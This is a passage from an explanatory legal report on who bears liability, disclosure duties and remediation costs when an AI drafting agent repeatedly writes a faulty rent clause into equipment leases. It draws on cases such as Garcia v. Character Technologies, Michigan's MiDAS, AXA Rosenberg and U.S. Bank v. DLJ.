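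English courts have decided very few cases about liability for AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body with government backing, published a detailed Legal Statement on how the courts would probably approach such cases. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

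The statement covers harm that nobody intended. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the exclusions, including legal issues about how AI forms contracts and the use of AI by public authorities. The statement therefore addresses who pays if the quarterly clause causes harm, but not whether the clause binds the lessees.

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within the supply chain and negligence to govern most of the rest. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, exposure depends largely on how specialised the product is. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool makes harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. By this reasoning, the vendor of a lease-drafting agent is more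 exposed than the developer of its model, and could have to pay for losses that it cannot recover from the developer.

The overcharged lessee still doesn't have much of a claim against either. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law has generally allowed negligence claims for purely financial loss only where the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant. A vendor that deals only with the lessor has not normally assumed responsibility to the lessees.

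Several of the taskforce's other conclusions could matter to a lessor or its vendor:

- A software company that issues updates to fix known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but doubts that companies will stop issuing updates, since doing nothing could also breach a duty and would make losses more likely.
- If a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs, much as a deployer replays its saved requests.
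- Where several parties' breaches combined to cause one harm, it may be enough that each contributed materially. The faulty clause might, for instance, result from both a vague instruction and a poorly tested update.
- A court can reduce a user's damages if the user ignored warnings or did nothing when errors first appeared.

The taskforce would place responsibility for a chatbot's false statements mainly on the business the chatbot appears to speak for. Fraud requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. That person need not have read the message, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting up or deploying the system.

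Liability without fault is even narrower. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Most drafting software would therefore fall outside the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing whether that should change.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

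EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly extends product liability to software, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The vendor would count as the manufacturer, and the developer could also be liable if its model is a defective component. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the vendor or developer was careless.

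Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A recital confirms that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. An overcharged lessee, even a consumer, therefore cannot use the directive to recover the overcharge.

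The directive covers the injury of a worker hurt by the uninspected forklift, but another difficulty is that it does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view under the old law in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a lease with a missing clause is also just faulty information. The worker would reply that the defect is in the software that wrote the lease, and courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

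If the claim gets past that point, the directive makes it easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but dropped it.

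National tort law still applies alongside the directive and can allow broader recovery for financial loss. French law has no general economic loss rule, and its highest court allows an outsider to sue over someone else's breach of contract if the breach caused the outsider's loss. Since 2024, the defendant has been able to rely on the contract's liability limits. A French lessee could therefore have a claim against the vendor that an English or German one would probably lack, but only up to the liability cap the lessor had accepted.

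### Whether AI is a product in the United States

US product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have long disagreed about software. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on generative AI. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable for supplying a component.

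The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other decisions are less favourable to claimants. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm which helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and guidance. A drafting agent is open to the same objection. If a fault lets it complete a lease without the deal data, that looks like a design defect, but a vendor would describe the resulting clause as mere text.

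Even a clear ruling that AI is a product would do little for the lessees, because the economic loss rule applies to products too. Such a ruling would mainly help people with physical injuries, who could then sue without proving negligence in the usual way.

State legislatures have begun to settle narrower points. Yao explains that under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that the system acted autonomously. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

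In other injury cases, a jury may have to divide the fault among everyone involved. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI. About 36% placed some fault on the AI itself. Those participants then learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault and had to divide it again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Depending on the method of calculation, the victim or the user picked up some of the AI's share in 27% to 73% of these cases. The scenarios were short written descriptions without lawyers' arguments, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain. Shifting fault onto an injured worker could still be costly, since a few states deny any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

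### How a mass tort proceeds

Suppose 400 workers are hurt by leased forklifts and sue in federal courts across the country. Their injuries and medical histories differ too much for most judges to certify a class, but they all want the same logs and experts. A mass tort proceeding lets them share the work of obtaining the logs and preparing the experts, while each keeps an individual claim.

First, a panel of seven judges can transfer all the federal cases to one judge for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Under Rule 16.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since December 2025, that judge should hold an early conference to plan the case. The parties report beforehand on matters such as who should lead for the claimants and how each side will show the factual basis for its claims and defences. Early exchange matters because a large proceeding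 attracts claims with little evidence. Each worker could be asked for the lease, the accident report and some evidence that the brakes failed.

The lawyers then gather the shared evidence once. The judge rules on common disputes, such as whether an expert may testify that the agent dropped the inspection clause. A few representative cases go to trial as tests, often called bellwether trials. Their verdicts do not bind the other claimants, but they show both sides how juries respond to the evidence.

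The litigation over 3M's military earplugs shows how much results can vary between trials over the same product. More than 250,000 service members and veterans claimed hearing damage. Claimants won 10 of the 16 test trials held in 2021 and 2022, and 3M won the other 6. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion.

A settlement of this kind usually uses a grid that gives each claim points for the severity of the injury and adjusts them for the strength of the evidence. If the forklift defendants paid $30 million and the 400 claims added up to 60,000 points, each point would be worth $500. A worker with a broken leg might start with 100 points and lose 20 for having ignored a warning light, leaving 80 points, worth $40,000. The grid replaces hundreds of trials with a paper review, but it is cruder than a trial, and two people with the same points may have suffered quite differently.

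Claimants can refuse the offer, and any case that does not settle normally returns to the court it came from for trial. Defendants therefore often insist on the right to withdraw from the settlement unless nearly all claimants accept.

Some companies have tried to end the litigation more completely through bankruptcy. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, proposed a plan in which its owners, the Sackler family, would pay up to $6 billion in exchange for an end to opioid claims against them. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), holding that a bankruptcy plan cannot end claims against people or companies that have not filed for bankruptcy unless the claimants consent. A special statute still allows plans to do this without consent in asbestos cases. If a drafting vendor went bankrupt, its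 plan could deal with claims against the vendor, but an injured worker who did not consent could still sue the developer.

| | Class action | Mass tort |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Named plaintiffs and class lawyers act for everyone, and a judge must approve any settlement | Each person has a lawyer and decides whether to settle, though court-appointed lead lawyers run the shared work |
| Cost | Low for members, because the class shares one fee | Higher, because each claim needs its own records and usually its own lawyer |
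| Individual proof | Common questions must predominate | Each person must prove injury, cause and loss, or fit the settlement grid |
| Finality | A judgment or settlement binds everyone who did not opt out | Only those who accept a settlement, or whose own cases end, are bound |

A mass tort proceeding would serve the overcharged lessees badly. The transfer procedure covers contract disputes, but only those already in federal court. Federal courts can generally hear a state-law claim between citizens of different states only if it exceeds $75,000, and each lessee has lost at most $5,485.29. Some states have their own procedures for coordinating lawsuits, but each lessee would still have to file a separate case.

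### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An automated error at Michigan's unemployment agency harmed tens of thousands of people. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud, and until August 2015 the system could make fraud findings without human review. MiDAS did not draft contracts, but the claims that followed raised the same questions about suppliers, financial loss and group procedure as a repeated drafting error would.

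According to the complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a lawsuit against the agency's staff and software suppliers, some errors came from a formula that spread each quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $462 in each of the 13 weeks. If that person had truthfully reported no income in March, the system could flag the claim as suspicious. It then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account the person no longer used. Failing to reply within ten days, or choosing certain answers, led to a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the benefits.

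The error rate depends on which cases one counts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, 93%, from a review of only some of the cases. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

| Fraud findings reviewed in 2017 | Number | Share reversed |
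|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

In total, 43,928 findings were reversed, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Some people had more than one, and Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. According to the state, most of those cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Nearly half of the findings in cases with an investigator were wrong. The reversal rate was still lower than in cases without one, which suggests that human review helped, though the investigators may also have received different kinds of cases.

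In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted that such a system could be expected to injure people claiming benefits, but he dismissed the negligence and product liability claims against the suppliers under the economic loss rule. The plaintiffs had lost money and suffered distress but had not alleged a physical injury, and Patti Jo Cahoo's eviction did not change the result. The warranty claims also failed, because the plaintiffs had neither bought the software nor received any promises about it. An overcharged lessee who sued a drafting vendor in Michigan would face all of these objections.

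Lawson found that the suppliers had worked so closely with the state that they could be liable for violating constitutional rights, including the right to a fair procedure. In 2021 he found enough evidence of causation for that claim to continue against two of them, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The plaintiffs could continue against the suppliers only because the suppliers' customer was a government, so a private lessor's customers could not bring the same claim.

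The plaintiffs also had difficulty suing as a group. The court refused to certify a class, and only four plaintiffs remained when the case reached the Sixth Circuit in 2023. The Sixth Circuit gave two agency supervisors immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). By then the evidence showed that these four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, contrary to the broader account in the complaint. The claims against the two suppliers were still pending.

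A separate class action against the state, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was more successful. It twice reached the Michigan Supreme Court, which held in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their rights under the Michigan constitution. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said that each would recover more than 100% of their losses, with additional payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

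Those 3,200 people were a small fraction of everyone affected. Time limits excluded some of the others, because the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the deadline for giving notice of a claim ran from the date the state took a person's money. The state's own review reached far more people and led to $20.8 million in refunds, announced more than six years before the settlement payments began. Recipients did not have to prove their individual cases in court.

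## Disclosing the error to investors and answering securities claims

The faulty rent clauses can also harm investors. If the lessor is a listed company, investors may have paid too much for its shares because its profits included the overcharge. The company then has to decide whether its shareholders need to know about the error. If the lessor sold its leases to investors, those investors may have paid for rent that the lessees do not owe, and the lessor may have to buy the faulty leases back.

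### When small sums become material

Companies must get material facts right in what they tell investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts many companies' assumption that an error below 5% of profit is immaterial, but only as a starting point. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not binding, but auditors follow it closely.

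To apply the 5% test, the lessor needs to know how much it overstated its income. US accounting rules generally require a lessor to spread the rent from an ordinary equipment rental evenly over the term. The quarterly clause adds $5,485.29 to each lease's rent over three years, so a lessor that took its figures from the lease text would overstate its income by a third of that per lease each year, or $2,194,116 a year across the 1,200 leases. After one year, it would owe refunds of $661,056. The other $1,533,060 is rent it recorded before billing and would now have to write off.

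The table compares these amounts with a year's pre-tax profit at two companies, assuming that all the leases start together and profits stay level.

| Measure | Amount | Company earning $50 million | Company earning $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds due after one year | $661,056 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| Income overstated each year | $2,194,116 | 4.4% | 0.04% |
| Total over three years | $6,582,348 | 13.2% | 0.13% |

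At the smaller company, the error stays under 5% each year. The bulletin discusses a similar case, a 4% overstatement of net income, and the staff conclude that the company cannot simply assume it is immaterial. Small errors that recur can also add up. Since 2006, SEC staff have told companies to measure an error both by its effect on the current year and by the total that has built up. On the second measure, the smaller company's error reaches 8.8% after two years and 13.2% after three.

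The lessor cannot subtract from these figures the $327,240 it hopes to recover on the 300 leases with no increase, because accounting rules generally bar a company from recording an uncertain gain. But it may have other arguments. Companies often tell the SEC that an error above 5% is immaterial, for instance because profits were unusually low that year, and the agency usually defers to them.

At the larger company, the error would matter only in particular circumstances. The SEC staff's examples include an error that hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or earns managers a bonus. An error in a small division also matters more if management has presented that division as important to the company's future. If the leasing division earned $20 million, the yearly overstatement would be 11% of its profit. Investors may also care more about what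 else the agent wrote than about the rents. A company that used the same agent for its loan agreements would have to check those before calling the error small.

Listed companies must also keep accounts that are accurate in reasonable detail, even for immaterial items. According to the bulletin, insignificant mistakes from a routine process generally do not breach this duty. Leaving a known mistake uncorrected is harder to defend when correcting it would cost little.

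### Accounting for probable losses

A separate US accounting rule, ASC 450, covers losses that depend on a future event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. How a company accounts for such a loss depends on how likely it is.

| Likelihood of loss | What the company does | Lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, and the company can estimate it | Records the loss now | Refunds that the lessor has decided to pay |
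| Reasonably possible, or probable but impossible to estimate | Describes it in the notes to the accounts, with an estimate or range if possible | A class action that the lessor may lose |
| Remote | Usually nothing | A claim that the courts have repeatedly rejected |

The lessor can use a sample to estimate the loss before anyone has counted the affected leases. If 30 of 300 sampled leases contain the error, the estimated first-year refunds range from about $470,000 to $920,000, and the lessor would record the best estimate, $661,056. If no figure in a range is a better estimate than the others, US rules require the company to record the lowest. International standards, which most listed companies in Europe use, generally call for the midpoint. They also require a company to record a loss once it is more likely than not, which is usually a lower threshold than "probable" in the United States.

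If no lessee has complained, a US company need not disclose a possible claim unless someone will probably make one. A lessor about to write to 1,200 customers about an overcharge can hardly rely on that exception.

After one year, the lessor's future rent still includes $5,921,292 of overcharges that it will have to give up. The lessor would not record this as a loss under ASC 450, but an investor forecasting its income from existing leases would want to know about it. Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to report known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income.

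If the error made past accounts materially wrong and the company concludes that investors should no longer rely on them, it has four business days to say so in a public filing. Stock exchange rules may then require it to recover bonuses that it calculated from the inflated profits.

### The elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim

Rule 10b-5 is the main US rule against securities fraud. Suppose the lessor's audit team confirms the error in March. In its quarterly report in May, the lessor attributes higher leasing income to strong demand. In September, it announces the overcharges, and its shares fall from $40 to $34.

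An investor must first identify a false or misleading statement. Silence alone is not enough under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a fuel oil that typically contained close to 3% sulfur. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41%. An investor argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the problem, so its silence was fraud.

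The Court unanimously disagreed. Under Rule 10b-5(b), a company is liable for a half-truth, a statement that leaves out a critical qualification, but not for a pure omission, where it says nothing. The lessor's silence in March therefore gives investors no claim. The May report does give them one if the error is material, because the lessor explained the rise in income without mentioning that some of the increase came from overcharging customers.

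The lessor still can't safely keep quiet about the error, because the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself. If the lessor sells new shares or bonds to the public, Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes it liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement, whether or not it knew of the error.

Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, the investor must prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. The complaint must allege facts that make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. If the audit team had told nobody, the claim would probably fail, since courts are reluctant to combine what different employees knew. An email to the finance director in April would make the claim much stronger.

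Only people who bought or sold shares can sue. Few of them will have read the May report, but under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts presume that they relied on it by trading at the market price, which reflects public information about a widely traded company. This makes class actions practical. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

The investor must also show that the misleading statement caused the loss. If $2 of the $6 fall had other causes, someone who bought at $40 in June could recover up to $4 a share. For ten million such shares, damages could reach $40 million, about six times the three-year overcharge.

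Delay by itself is riskier in Europe. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it, with limited exceptions. The UK has a similar rule, and its Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets investors sue over a dishonest delay in publishing information.

### Later assurances about AI controls

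A company that reassures investors after finding an error pattern can expose itself to new claims. "We check every lease against the agreed terms" is false if staff check only a sample. A true statement can also become misleading when the facts change. Suppose a lessor warns in each annual report that AI errors "could" affect its contracts. Once the lessor has found 1,200 faulty leases, the same warning implies that no such errors have occurred yet. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when some already had. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

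Executives of US listed companies must also certify their financial controls. The lessor could have a material weakness in those controls even if the overcharge is small, because the test is whether the controls might fail to catch a material error. If the lessor enters rents straight into its accounts from leases nobody has read, its executives would find it hard to certify that the controls work.

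Most shareholder suits over AI have so far concerned companies' claims about what their systems could do. Zillow used a pricing algorithm to buy homes and closed its home-buying business in 2021 after heavy losses. Investors alleged that the company had praised improvements in its pricing while staff were raising offers above the algorithm's figures. A federal judge in Seattle let part of the case proceed in 2022 and certified a class in 2024. In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio allowed claims against Upstart, an online lending company, over specific statements that its AI model adapted to economic changes and outperformed traditional credit scores. The judge dismissed claims over vaguer praise. On this evidence, a specific statement such as "our AI cut drafting errors by 80%" is riskier than general praise such as "we have excellent technology".

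Promptly correcting a misstatement can reduce the penalty. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which it accused of exaggerating how well its AI took drive-through orders without human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation, its finances and remedial steps that included corrected disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025).

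### The directors' duty to oversee

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the *Caremark* line of cases makes directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or consciously ignored its warnings. Since 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery has applied a similar duty to senior officers.

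These claims rarely succeed because they require more than carelessness. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim went forward over a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the company's most important legal risk. Accurate contracts are similarly central to a leasing company, so its board should at least receive reports on how the drafting agent performs.

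Delaware courts distinguish between failing to prevent a bad business outcome and allowing the company to break the law. Failing to detect a drafting error looks like the first. The directors would face a much greater risk of liability if they read the March audit and let the company keep billing rent that it knew the lessees had not agreed to.

### When investors buy the agreements

An equipment lease can become part of a security, though an ordinary one isn't a security by itself. In *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), a company sold payphones to investors for about $7,000 each and leased them back for $82 a month. The Supreme Court held that such a scheme can be a security even though the return is fixed. If a drafting agent wrote the wrong monthly payment into thousands of these contracts, the contracts would misstate the return on the investment.

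More often, a company securitises its leases or loans by pooling them and selling them to a trust, which pays investors from the money it collects. The seller makes promises about each asset, for instance that a schedule of its terms is accurate. If a promise is false in a way that seriously harms investors, the seller usually has to correct the problem or buy the asset back.

Suppose the lessor securitised all 12,000 leases. The source of the schedule determines which leases are a problem for the investors:

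- If the lessor copied the rents from the lease text, the 1,200 quarterly leases promise more than the lessees should pay. The investors would lose $5,485.29 on each one, or 12.9% of the written rent.
- If it copied the rents from its deal records, the schedule is right for those leases. The shortfall is then on the 300 leases with no increase, at $1,090.80 each.

### Loan-by-loan notice in U.S. Bank v. DLJ

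New York's highest court made it much harder for investors bringing buyback claims to use a sample to prove that a large pool is full of defects. The case concerned 5,149 home loans that DLJ Mortgage Capital, part of Credit Suisse, had securitised in 2007. The contract gave DLJ 90 days to correct or buy back a defective loan after discovering the defect or receiving notice of it.

Before it sued, U.S. Bank, the trustee for the investors, sent letters listing some defective loans. According to Orrick (2022), DLJ's law firm, one letter from December 2011 also warned that the pool remained under scrutiny and that more defective loans might follow. The trustee's expert later reviewed 1,059 loans and judged 783 defective, but the letters had listed only 303 of those, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *The “Sole Remedy Repurchase Protocol” in This Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities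 Case*.

A lower appeals court accepted the general warning as notice of the other 480 loans. In March 2022 the Court of Appeals reversed in *U.S. Bank National Association v. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc.*, over a partial dissent. Writing for the majority, Chief Judge DiFiore read the contract as requiring notice of each loan, because the parties had written the buyback procedure to apply to individual loans. The court also held that the trustee could not add the missing loans later and treat them as part of its original claim.

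The trustee could still try to prove that DLJ had discovered the defects itself, but it largely failed at trial (Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Bank N.A. v DLJ Mtge. Capital, Inc.*). The judge required evidence that DLJ knew or should have known of defects in individual loans or identifiable groups of loans. The trustee relied mostly on general evidence, such as DLJ's weak quality checks and its doubts about certain lenders, and proved discovery for only 34 of the 480. DLJ was liable for 210 of the 783 loans.

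Under a contract with the same wording, a trustee for the lease investors would have to identify all 1,200 quarterly leases. If the trustee read 300 leases, found 30 bad ones and wrote that a tenth of the pool was probably defective, it would have given notice of only those 30, which account for $164,559 of the $6,582,348 overcharge. New York also allows only six years to sue, generally from the date the seller made its promises, so claims over leases that the trustee finds later may be too late.

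But a repeated drafting error is easier to trace than careless lending. Once the lessor searches its database and lists every lease with a quarterly clause, it has discovered an identifiable group, and the 90 days would probably start for all 1,200 leases without notice from the trustee. A sample alone would not start the 90 days for leases nobody has read.

Buying the leases back could require far more cash than the error costs. After one year, the remaining rent on the 1,200 leases is $36,030,252 as written and $30,108,960 as agreed. If the buyback price were the full written amount, the lessor would pay $36 million at once and collect $30 million from the lessees over two years. The lessor would do better to persuade the trustee to accept the $5.9 million difference as a correction.

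Investors who claim that the sales documents misled them may not have to prove their case loan by loan. In *FHFA v. Nomura*, a federal agency sued over documents that described groups of home loans, and the trial judge accepted a random sample as proof that the descriptions were false. The Second Circuit upheld a judgment of about $806 million in 2017. A similar sample of leases could prove that a prospectus wrongly described the pool's rents as accurate, even if it wouldn't be enough to make the lessor buy back any lease that nobody had read.

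### The AXA Rosenberg coding error

The closest securities precedent for an automated error across many accounts involves AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager that used a computer model to choose shares for clients such as pension funds, largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, such as holding too much of one industry. Another part, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns and recommended a portfolio.

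The company introduced a new risk model in April 2007. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer, and nobody independently checked their work. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale. For example, a risk of 5% sent as 0.05 would be read as 0.05%. The optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common.

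An employee noticed the error in June 2009 while testing a newer version and urged the company to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder and chairman, refused. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes how Rosenberg told staff to keep quiet about the error, leave it until the next version and not inform the chief investment officer.

Clients were already complaining about poor returns and heavy exposure to particular industries. Staff blamed market volatility and told one client that the disabled risk controls were working. A London team investigating the complaints was getting close to the cause, and in early September some of those who knew about the error admitted it to the team. An investment committee approved the correction later that month, but some of its members did not know they were fixing a mistake. In October, Rosenberg told the board he was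 "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

The chief executive learned of the error in late November, when an employee came forward, and an internal investigation ran until mid-March 2010. The company told the SEC on 31 March, at the end of the first day of an inspection, and told its clients on 15 April, more than nine months after the error was first discovered.

The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $216,806,864, by an outside firm's estimate. That is an average of about $357,000 per affected portfolio. The company's policy required staff to notify the chief executive, chief investment officer or general counsel of any control failure that caused an actual loss of $25,000.

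AXA Rosenberg repaid the full loss and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither admitted wrongdoing. According to the SEC (2012), the cases were the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. The SEC took no action against a senior executive who had pressed for the chief executive to be told of the error and who later cooperated.

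A pension fund in Guam sued, calling the repayment "wholly insufficient" (Charette). In November 2011, the company agreed to pay investors another $65 million, subject to court approval. By then its assets under management had fallen from about $70 billion to $29 billion, partly because clients withdrew money over the error (Stempel, in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*). The repayment, penalties and settlement totaled about $309 million.

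The main charge was concealment. In a statement from the SEC (2011), the agency's enforcement director accused Rosenberg of choosing "concealment over candor." But the SEC also charged the firm that built the model with having inadequate compliance procedures, because poor testing had left the error undetected for more than two years. Prompt disclosure would not necessarily have prevented that charge.

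The case applies less closely to what a lessor must tell its lessees, because investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests and disclose all material facts. A lessor normally owes its lessees no such duty, although it cannot lie to them about the rent.

### Two Sigma's known weakness

A more recent case shows that a company can face penalties for failing to fix a known weakness, even if it repays its clients. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, part of which was for violating whistleblower protections. The SEC alleged that Two Sigma's staff knew by 2019 that employees could change the settings of its trading models without approval, and that the firm did not fix the problem until 2023.

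One employee, Jian Wu, allegedly exploited the weakness. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses Wu of secretly altering at least 14 models between 2021 and 2023 to copy other models' forecasts, while presenting the results as original to earn higher pay. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Prosecutors have also criminally charged Wu.

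| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the loss | An accidental coding error | Alleged deliberate changes by an employee |
| Repaid to clients | $217 million | $165 million |
| Company's penalty | $25 million | $90 million |
| Main failure by the company | Hiding the error from clients | Leaving a known weakness open |

For a deployer, the equivalent of Two Sigma's weakness might be that branch staff can edit the drafting agent's standing instructions without approval. If the deployer ignores a report of this and someone later changes "year" to "quarter", the deployer will find it hard to present the faulty leases as an unforeseeable accident.

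## Repairing thousands of agreements and paying refunds

The lessor can undo most of the damage without going to court, because it is free to charge less rent than a lease allows and to return money it should not have taken. It first stops charging under the faulty clause, then notifies the lessees, corrects the wording, pays refunds, resolves disputes, has an outsider check the work and keeps a record. The cost of the repair depends mainly on how soon the lessor starts.

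| Months since the leases began | Refund per lease | Refunds on 1,200 leases | Added by one more month of wrong bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $90.00 | $108,000 | $73,080 |
| 12 | $550.88 | $661,056 | $114,611 |
| 24 | $2,317.01 | $2,780,412 | $247,044 |
| 36 | $5,485.29 | $6,582,348 | None, because the leases have ended |

Some other costs grow faster than the refunds. Simple interest at 3% a year would add about $5,700 after 12 months and $188,000 after 36 months. By then, some lessees will also have moved, closed down or hired lawyers.

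### Stopping the wrong bills

The lessor can cap the rent in its billing system at the agreed annual rate before anyone has decided what each lease means. Capping all 1,267 leases that the search flagged is safer than capping only those that staff have confirmed as faulty. The cap changes nothing for a lessee who already pays annual increases, whereas a month spent reading the leases first, starting at month 13, would add $114,611 in overcharges. If a few lessees did agree to quarterly increases, the lessor can tell them that the cap is temporary and bill the difference later.

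The lessor also needs to stop late fees, collection calls and repossessions, because a lessee who pays $1,030 in month 13 against a bill for $1,125.51 has paid the agreed rent in full. The lessor needs the bank's cooperation before it changes the bills on leases it has sold or pledged.

### Notifying the lessees

Writing to all 12,000 lessees would reach those whose faulty leases the search missed, but it would also worry thousands whose leases are correct. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) faced the same choice when it designed a compensation scheme for car loans. It had planned for lenders to write to every customer, but in its final rules the FCA (2026) told them to contact only people who had complained, were potentially owed money or had run out of time to claim. It also dropped a requirement for recorded delivery. These changes helped cut the expected cost of running the scheme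 by more than 40%.

Many people do not recognise a refund notice when they get one. For *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the FTC showed sample settlement emails to an online panel. Of the respondents who read an email, 49.3% understood that it concerned a settlement or refund, and 40.5% understood how to get the money. A short, simple version made the next steps clearer but also made people more suspicious. Leaving the amount out of the subject line improved understanding and increased the share who said they would open the email. These results may not fully apply to lessees, because the panel did not see the emails in their own inboxes and a lessee is more likely to trust a company it pays every month.

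A letter with the lessee's next rent bill would avoid some of that suspicion. It should give the rent as written, the rent as agreed, the refund, the payment date and a person to contact. The lessor's lawyers may resist such a frank letter because a court could treat it as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 protects offers to settle a disputed claim, but probably not a refund that the lessor announces before anyone has complained. If the letter is vague, though, a lessee who does not understand the error may not notice that the refund is too small.

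### Correcting the wording

Most people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. In the FTC's sample of settlements, only 0.01% of people who received a notice opted out. If the lessor asks all 1,200 lessees to sign an amendment, many won't, and their leases will keep the quarterly clause. The lessor can instead send each lessee a signed promise to charge no more than the annual rate, and let anyone who objects write back. A lessee who wants firmer protection can countersign it. Section 2A-208 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes an agreed amendment binding even if the lessee gives nothing in return. In England, the lessor could sign a single deed in favour of all the lessees.

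This works only when the correction favours the lessee, because silence does not normally count as consent to a higher rent.

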